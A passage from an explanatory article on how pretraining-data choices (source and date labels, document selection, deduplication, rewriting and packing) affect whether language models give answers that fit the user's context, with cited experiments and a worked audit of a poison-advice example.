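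The researchers also used the same method to produce a mismatch deliberately. They took a prompt about why Julius Caesar was assassinated and labelled it as a personal blog on fashion and beauty. With γ at 2, the model's output attributed the assassination to "his taste in makeup", and with γ at 4, to his wearing too much jewellery.

Even a sensible source label can lead a model to get facts wrong. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi labelled the prompt "Paris is known for" with the address of a medical news site, the model continued it with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays, neither of which came from Paris.

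A company that runs a chatbot for British tenants could use the same label for every conversation. A general assistant would have to choose a label for each question, often without the information whose absence caused the mismatch.

### Do labels make answers fit the user's country?

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, come much closer to measuring mismatched responses. Their benchmark uses the same question, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", for two countries with different right answers. To pass, a model has to shift its preference towards the right answer for each country, so a model that always gave the American answer would fail.

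The researchers trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. For one version, they put each article's web address, country and continent in front of it, and for the other they used only the article. They tested both versions on 1,700 pairs, labelling each prompt with the country and continent. The table gives the share of pairs that each model passed.

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
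|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with labels therefore helped a little when the prompt also had a label. Increasing the model's size helped far more, by about 15 percentage points even without labelled training. The best model still failed on about three quarters of the pairs. These models are small and had no post-training before this test, so the figures don't show how often a current assistant would fail.

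The effect of labelled training is also uncertain, because the researchers compared only one pair of models at each size. They repeated the test five times with the answer options in a different order, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

Without a country in the prompt, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so every model scores zero, however much labelled training it has had. On a separate measure of accuracy, the larger model scored 9.2 percentage points higher on these ambiguous questions with labels in both training and the prompt than with labels in neither. Much of that gain could have come just from stating the country in the prompt.

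With source labels in both training and testing, a single model trained on news from four continents predicted each continent's articles better, as measured by lower perplexity, than a matching model without labels. This supports the idea that labels help one model keep several contexts apart, but predicting Asian news articles better doesn't guarantee that the model will give a user in India the right answer.

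### Labels for dates

Date labels should help with outdated answers in the same way. In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues trained models on text labelled with timestamps. Without a label, a model still answers as of some date, and the date researchers find can depend on how they measure it.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses that models associate with different years to estimate which year they treat as the present. For 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for effective cutoffs based on Wikipedia pages. For RedPajama, verb tenses gave 2021, two years later than its effective cutoff. A model may therefore use verb tenses that fit one year while recalling facts from another, and a date label would have to correct both.

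Adding a date can also have unwanted effects. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing the date in the system prompt (the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation) changed benchmark scores, including on tests of school mathematics, programming and translation, where the date should be irrelevant. A language model that checked the questions classified none of them as dependent on the date. The scores may have changed because the date acts as a cue to other features of text from that period.

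*TiMoE* uses the question's date to exclude models trained on later text, rather than putting the date in the prompt. The excluded models cannot influence the answer, whereas a model given a date in its prompt can still answer from the wrong year. The drawback is that each small model is trained on only part of the data.

### A label that the prompt can't override

A label in a prompt is more text, so later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model infers the source from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make it write like a Reddit user.

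The model MANCELLE-3B receives its labels through a separate input. One part of the network, the encoder, processes the labels. Another part generates the text and can use the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output, so a user's prompt can't rewrite the label.

The labels describe the meaning of the next segment of text, which is about 256 tokens long in pretraining. The researchers chose 844 features from the internal activations of another language model and marked some of them as present or absent in each segment. They also joined segments from different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next and the labels more useful. The model's potential gain from a label equals its loss from a missing context, because both are the information about the continuation that the earlier text doesn't provide.

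Castillo and colleagues report that their model was easier to steer than comparable open models controlled by prompts or changes to their activations, and that its text remained fluent. It also resisted prompts designed to counteract the steering. Compared with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a strong model, its steering was only competitive, but it was much more robust. A smaller version also did better than an ordinary model with the same parameter count and training recipe, which is better evidence that the design helped.

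These tests measure whether the model follows a chosen label, not whether the label suits the user. When nobody supplies a label, the model predicts the features of the next segment from the text so far. If a parent asks only "how do I cure poison?", the model could still predict the label for a game, and the separate input would then help it keep answering as if the question were about a game.

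## Can selecting, rewriting or rearranging documents help?

Besides adding labels to documents, developers can change the training text itself by selecting different documents, removing copies, rewriting passages, or changing which documents share a training sequence.

The mixture formula helps predict what each change could do, because a context's weight in it depends on p(c), how common the context is in the corpus, and p(x|c), how often text from that context contains the words of the prompt.

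### Selecting documents

Selection mainly changes p(c). With fewer pages about games in the corpus, a question about poison is less likely to bring up a game.

Wettig and colleagues looked for better proportions of the 24 topics and 24 formats they had sorted the web into. They trained 512 small models on random mixtures and measured how well each one predicted the right answers on MMLU, which tests general knowledge and problem solving, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They fitted a regression to these results to predict the best mixture. They then trained models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and gave them nine tests. The average score was 51.6% with the original proportions and 54.6% with the new ones.

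Quality filters gave similar gains. The average was 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter, which rates pages for educational value, and 55.1% with the DCLM filter, which favours text similar to a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Using the new proportions and then filtering within each category raised these averages to 56.2% and 56.1%.

A quality filter also changes the mixture, even though nobody has set the proportions. The table gives some examples, with topics in the first three rows and formats in the last three. Every page has one topic and one format.

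| Category | Original corpus | Mixture chosen for the two tests | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Games | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 25.5% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

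The original corpus has about twice as much text on health as on games. The FineWeb-Edu filter raises that ratio to 24, while the DCLM filter lowers it to 1.6. If wording about poison remained as common within each topic as it was before filtering, FineWeb-Edu would multiply the odds of a medical answer over a game answer by 11, and DCLM would cut them by a quarter. A developer who compared only average scores would miss this difference.

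Wettig and colleagues tested how much each filter's gain depended on its mix of topics and formats by replacing the documents it selected with random ones in the same proportions. The random documents kept 84% of the gain from the FineWeb-Edu filter but only 35% of the gain from the DCLM filter. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore seems to come from its mix of topics and formats.

The best mixture also depends on the test. The mixture predicted to work best for MMLU cut sports and fitness from 7.3% of the text to 0.1%, while the one for HellaSwag raised it to 12.3%. Wettig and colleagues caution that these predictions are sensitive to noise and may not suit models of other sizes.

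Broad categories can group together documents that differ in important ways. SlimPajama, a widely used corpus, is divided by source into seven parts, including GitHub, Wikipedia and C4, but C4 alone contains both science and entertainment. In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) divided the corpus into 12 topics. They tested two mixing methods on models with 1.3 billion parameters, and average scores were 0.5 and 0.9 points higher with topics than with sources. Simple changes to the topic proportions worked at least as well. Cutting entertainment from 23.91% to 10%, before rescaling the total to 100%, raised the average score from 43.5 to 44.6. Raising science from 5.73% to 35.73% instead gave 45.1.

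Neither study counted mismatched responses or sorted pages by country or date. A page about a flat on the first floor has the same topic in Leeds and Chicago, so changing that topic's share doesn't change the balance between the two meanings of "first floor". If developers did sort by country and raised the British share from 20% to 50%, a prompt containing "flat" would get the British answer with a probability of 94% instead of 79%. But with random sampling, Americans who gave no cue would get the wrong answer half the time, instead of a fifth of the time. Selection can move errors from one group of users to another, but it can't provide the user's country when the prompt doesn't indicate it.

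### Removing copies

Deduplication also changes p(c), because each copy of a page counts separately. Suppose 30 copies of one page give the old height of Mount Bartle Frere, and ten copies of another give the new one. A model that matches this corpus assigns the old height a probability of 75%. With one copy of each page, the probability falls to 50%. Deduplication helps here because the outdated page had more copies, but it would do harm if the current page had more.

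It usually leaves similar wording from different contexts in place, because the standard method, MinHash, looks for documents that match almost throughout. In the version described by Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, a program breaks each document into overlapping strings of five characters. The similarity of two documents with sets of strings A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

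the number of strings they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the program summarises each document as 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Each number matches with a probability of about J, so the chance that at least one whole group matches is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 92% chance of matching, compared with 5% for a similarity of 0.5. The program then checks the matching pairs and treats those with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 as near-copies.

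Suppose a game forum and a book of household remedies both contain the sentence "drink milk, it clears poison right away", which has 35 five-character strings. If each page has 1,000 different strings and the pages share only these 35, their similarity is 35/1,965, or about 0.02. Common words would raise this somewhat, but both pages would stay in the corpus.

Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, also remove repeated passages inside documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists templates, notices and quotations as examples of such passages. If the milk sentence were long enough to count as a repeated passage, such a pipeline would delete it from one of the two pages, regardless of which context was more useful.

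Semantic deduplication compares meaning instead of wording. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses it because a page captured twice, with a small update in between, can escape the usual comparison of wording. Semantic deduplication would catch the two versions of a page about the mountain, but the program would then have to discard one of the heights. It could also confuse contexts by treating a joke and a manual about the same subject as duplicates, because similarity of content reflects topic much more than format.

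The rule for choosing which copy to keep also affects which cues survive. The pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025) gives priority to newer documents, while Alrashed and Orabona keep whichever copy their program processes first. Suppose a forum page from 2011 has a date and the thread title "Survival games", and a page from 2023 repeats the post without either. A rule that prioritises newer documents would keep the 2023 page and lose the date and title.

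Better records could reduce this loss. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-copies but records the group's size, which its developers use to decide how often to repeat the document in training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) also stores the number of copies, so users can reconstruct the original distribution of the web. It notes that this number can be a sign of quality, because people may repost a well-regarded article on many sites. However, a count doesn't record where the copies came from. Developers could also store the address and date of every copy, or keep the copy with the most cues, but these are proposals.

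### Rewriting passages

Rewriting can add a cue to text that lacks one, which changes p(x|c). For example, if most posts about a game name it after rewriting, fewer of them will resemble a question that mentions no game.

Developers already rewrite training text, but usually to get more use out of a limited supply. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 versions of each document, rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B as Wikipedia articles, lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that matching this result without rewriting would take 1.48 times as much real text.

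The experiment measured prediction and benchmark scores, not mismatched responses, which this style of rewriting could make more common. An encyclopaedia article based on the milk post might leave out the players' slang and state plainly that milk cures poison, which would make it look more like medical text. The rewritten versions were also shorter, averaging 708 tokens compared with 1,243 for the originals, so they had less room for cues.

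Other kinds of rewriting would target mismatches more directly, but Kim and colleagues didn't test these proposals. One is to write the missing date, place or speaker into the text. "Drink milk, it clears poison right away" could become "In this survival game, drinking milk clears poison right away". Unlike a source label at the start of the document, this cue stays with the sentence if packing cuts the document in two. But the rewriting program would need the page's address and headings. Without them it would have to guess the context, and a wrong guess would add a false statement to the training data.

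Developers could also vary sentence patterns so that models don't learn to associate a pattern with a subject, as they did in the syntactic template experiment. Suppose rewriting lowered a pattern's share of geography questions from 10% to 2%, while its share of all questions stayed at 1%. A question with that pattern would then be only twice as likely as the average question to be about geography, instead of ten times as likely. But varying patterns could also weaken useful cues, such as a series of short commands, which is a good sign of a recipe or a manual.

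Another proposal is to train on pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, the question could be how many floors above the street a first-floor home is, with a flat in Leeds in one prompt and an apartment in Chicago in the other. The shared words don't determine the answer, so the model can lower its loss only by using the cue to location. This could strengthen a cue that the model has learned too weakly. But if every example named a city, the model would get no practice with questions that don't, so the set should include some where the right response is to ask where the home is.

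### Rearranging documents

Packing determines what text comes before each training token, and that text often includes unrelated documents. Packing can therefore affect how much a model learns to rely on irrelevant text.

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same 150 billion tokens, arranged in different ways. The table gives results for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the last column is the average accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

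| Arrangement | Perplexity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents together | 9.07 | 8.0% |
| Documents from the same part of the corpus together | 8.85 | 7.9% |
| Documents with similar wording together | 8.29 | 8.2% |
| Attention between documents blocked | 8.08 | 11.0% |

Blocking attention lengthened training by about 4%, but it gave the best results on both measures. Models trained without it hadn't learned to ignore unrelated text. When the researchers joined two random documents with the usual marker between them, these models still placed 45% to 52% of their attention on the first document at the 256th token of the second.

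Grouping similar documents gave a score of 14.5% on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, compared with 12.6% for blocked attention and 10.5% for random packing. But documents with similar wording may come from different contexts, so this method could put the forum post about milk next to a first aid leaflet on poisoning. The experiments don't show whether that would teach the model to distinguish the two or make it confuse them more.

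Attention between documents is more clearly useful when the documents are closely related. When Kim and colleagues placed all the rewritten versions of a document together, followed by the original, and allowed attention between them, the estimated saving in real text rose from 1.48 to 1.64 times. But attention between documents can also slow training. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), models trained on packed documents needed to process more documents before they stopped improving, and blocking attention removed the difference. These results favour blocking attention between unrelated documents and allowing it between versions of the same one.

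Unsuitable text can do harm in two ways, because the model learns to predict each token and also uses it to predict later ones. To separate these roles, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the tokens in training text and used the replacements only as prediction targets, only as preceding text, or as both. Some replacements were random, while others were plausible words that a small language model chose to fit the preceding text.

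Random replacement tokens raised loss on clean text more than plausible ones when used as targets, but less when used as preceding text. This reversal appeared in GPT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen3 models. When the replacements played both roles, the two kinds raised loss by similar amounts, so an ordinary training run would have hidden the difference.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage from the plausible tokens, whose exact positions they knew. Leaving these tokens out of the loss repaired none of the damage, because the model still used them to predict later tokens. Adding a signal to the input that marked them as unreliable repaired about 40% of the damage.

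A fluent passage from the wrong context is more like a plausible replacement than a random one. If the result carries over to such passages, excluding them from the loss wouldn't be enough, and developers would also have to mark them or block attention to them. It may not carry over, because the replacement tokens were errors, while a post about a game is correct in its own context.

In another of their experiments, they had a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, then returned to the original wording. The first human word after the model's passage was harder to predict than after 32 random tokens. The model had written a fluent continuation without seeing what came next. Kim and colleagues also inserted generated passages into documents, but their generator saw the text on both sides and explained how one part led to the other. That method gave their best result, an estimated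 saving of 1.80 times. A program that adds a date or place to the middle of a document should therefore probably see the text on both sides.

### Does removing a context remove knowledge too?

Deleting every page about games would stop a model from learning that milk cures poison in a game. It would also leave the model less able to help players, and perhaps unable to recognise that a question is about a game. A player who asks how to cure poison in the game might then get first aid advice, which is also a mismatched response.

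Wettig and colleagues measured part of this drawback using their models' perplexity on text from the original corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 with the original proportions, 12.6 with the new mixture of topics and formats, 14.0 with the DCLM filter and 14.7 with the FineWeb-Edu filter. Some of the increase is harmless, because the original corpus includes spam. These figures are also averages, so they don't show how much worse the models became at any one context, such as games.

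Other experiments suggest that filtering could do more harm in a rare context than it does on average. A filter could push a small context below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, under which a model learns almost none of that context's facts. The 4chan experiment suggests that the model could also become slightly worse at recognising that context.

Rare text can also be good text. Alrashed and Orabona combined several Arabic web datasets and kept only documents found in at least two of them, treating the overlap as a sign of quality. This cut 178 billion tokens to 54 billion and gave an average score of 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single dataset. But 94% of the documents in that dataset had survived deduplication against the others, so most of its good text was rare. Keeping only documents that appear in more than one dataset would discard much of it.

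These results are a strong reason not to delete a context that users need, but a weaker reason not to change its share moderately. The topic and format mixture raised perplexity only slightly, and Peng and colleagues improved the average score while more than halving entertainment's weight. When a passage is accurate in its own context and lacks only a cue, adding the cue is better because it keeps the knowledge.

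### A worked audit

Suppose the developers of an open model want to stop it from giving game advice to people who ask about real poisoning. They search the training corpus for passages that contain both "cure" and "poison" and take 200 at random. A search by wording suits this task better than a search by meaning, which could return medical pages that share no words with the question.

One person tags each passage's context using the original web page, including its address and headings. Automatic tools can help, but someone should check a sample by hand. The classifiers Wettig and colleagues built agreed with a much larger model's confident judgements of format 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% of the time for the worst category. In a test of the topics Peng and colleagues obtained by clustering, GPT-4o's first choice matched the assigned topic 57% of the time.

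A second person sees only the text the model would receive and notes whether anything in it reveals the context. Suppose the sample contains 120 medical passages, of which 18 have no cue, and 80 game passages, of which 42 have none. Games make up 40% of the passages but 70% of those without a cue. The 70% is the better guide to how a model will answer "How do I cure poison?", because that question has no cue either. With only 60 passages without a cue, the true figure could be about 12 percentage points higher or lower.

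The developers can now estimate what each intervention would do to the sample:

| Intervention | Game passages kept | Game passages without a cue | Medical passages without a cue | Games' share of passages without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Remove five copies of one game post | 75 | 37 | 18 | 67% |
| Remove half the game passages at random | 40 | 21 | 18 | 54% |
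| Name the game in 36 passages | 80 | 6 | 18 | 25% |

Removing half the game passages would discard a lot of text and still leave games as the more likely context. Rewriting passages to name the game works best in this example because so many of them lacked a cue. If nearly all of them had already named the game, rewriting would change little, and the developers should suspect that the model was failing to use the cues.

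The estimates assume that a model will match the frequencies in the corpus, so the developers still have to test this by training models. They train one small model on the original corpus and another on a version that names the game in every suitable passage, with the same data order and random seed. They train a third on a version with the same passages reworded without naming the game, because rewording alone might change the answers.

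They then ask each model three versions of the question several hundred times: "How do I cure poison?" alone, the same question after "My child ate some berries", and the same question after "My character was bitten in a cave". Suppose that naming the game lowers the rate of game advice from 60% to 20% for the bare question and from 15% to 3% for the child, while the rate for the character stays at 90%. The edit has reduced the mismatch without making the model worse at recognising a game. If the rate for the character had fallen to 50%, players would be getting the wrong answers instead. If the third model improved as much as the second, something other than the game's name caused the improvement.
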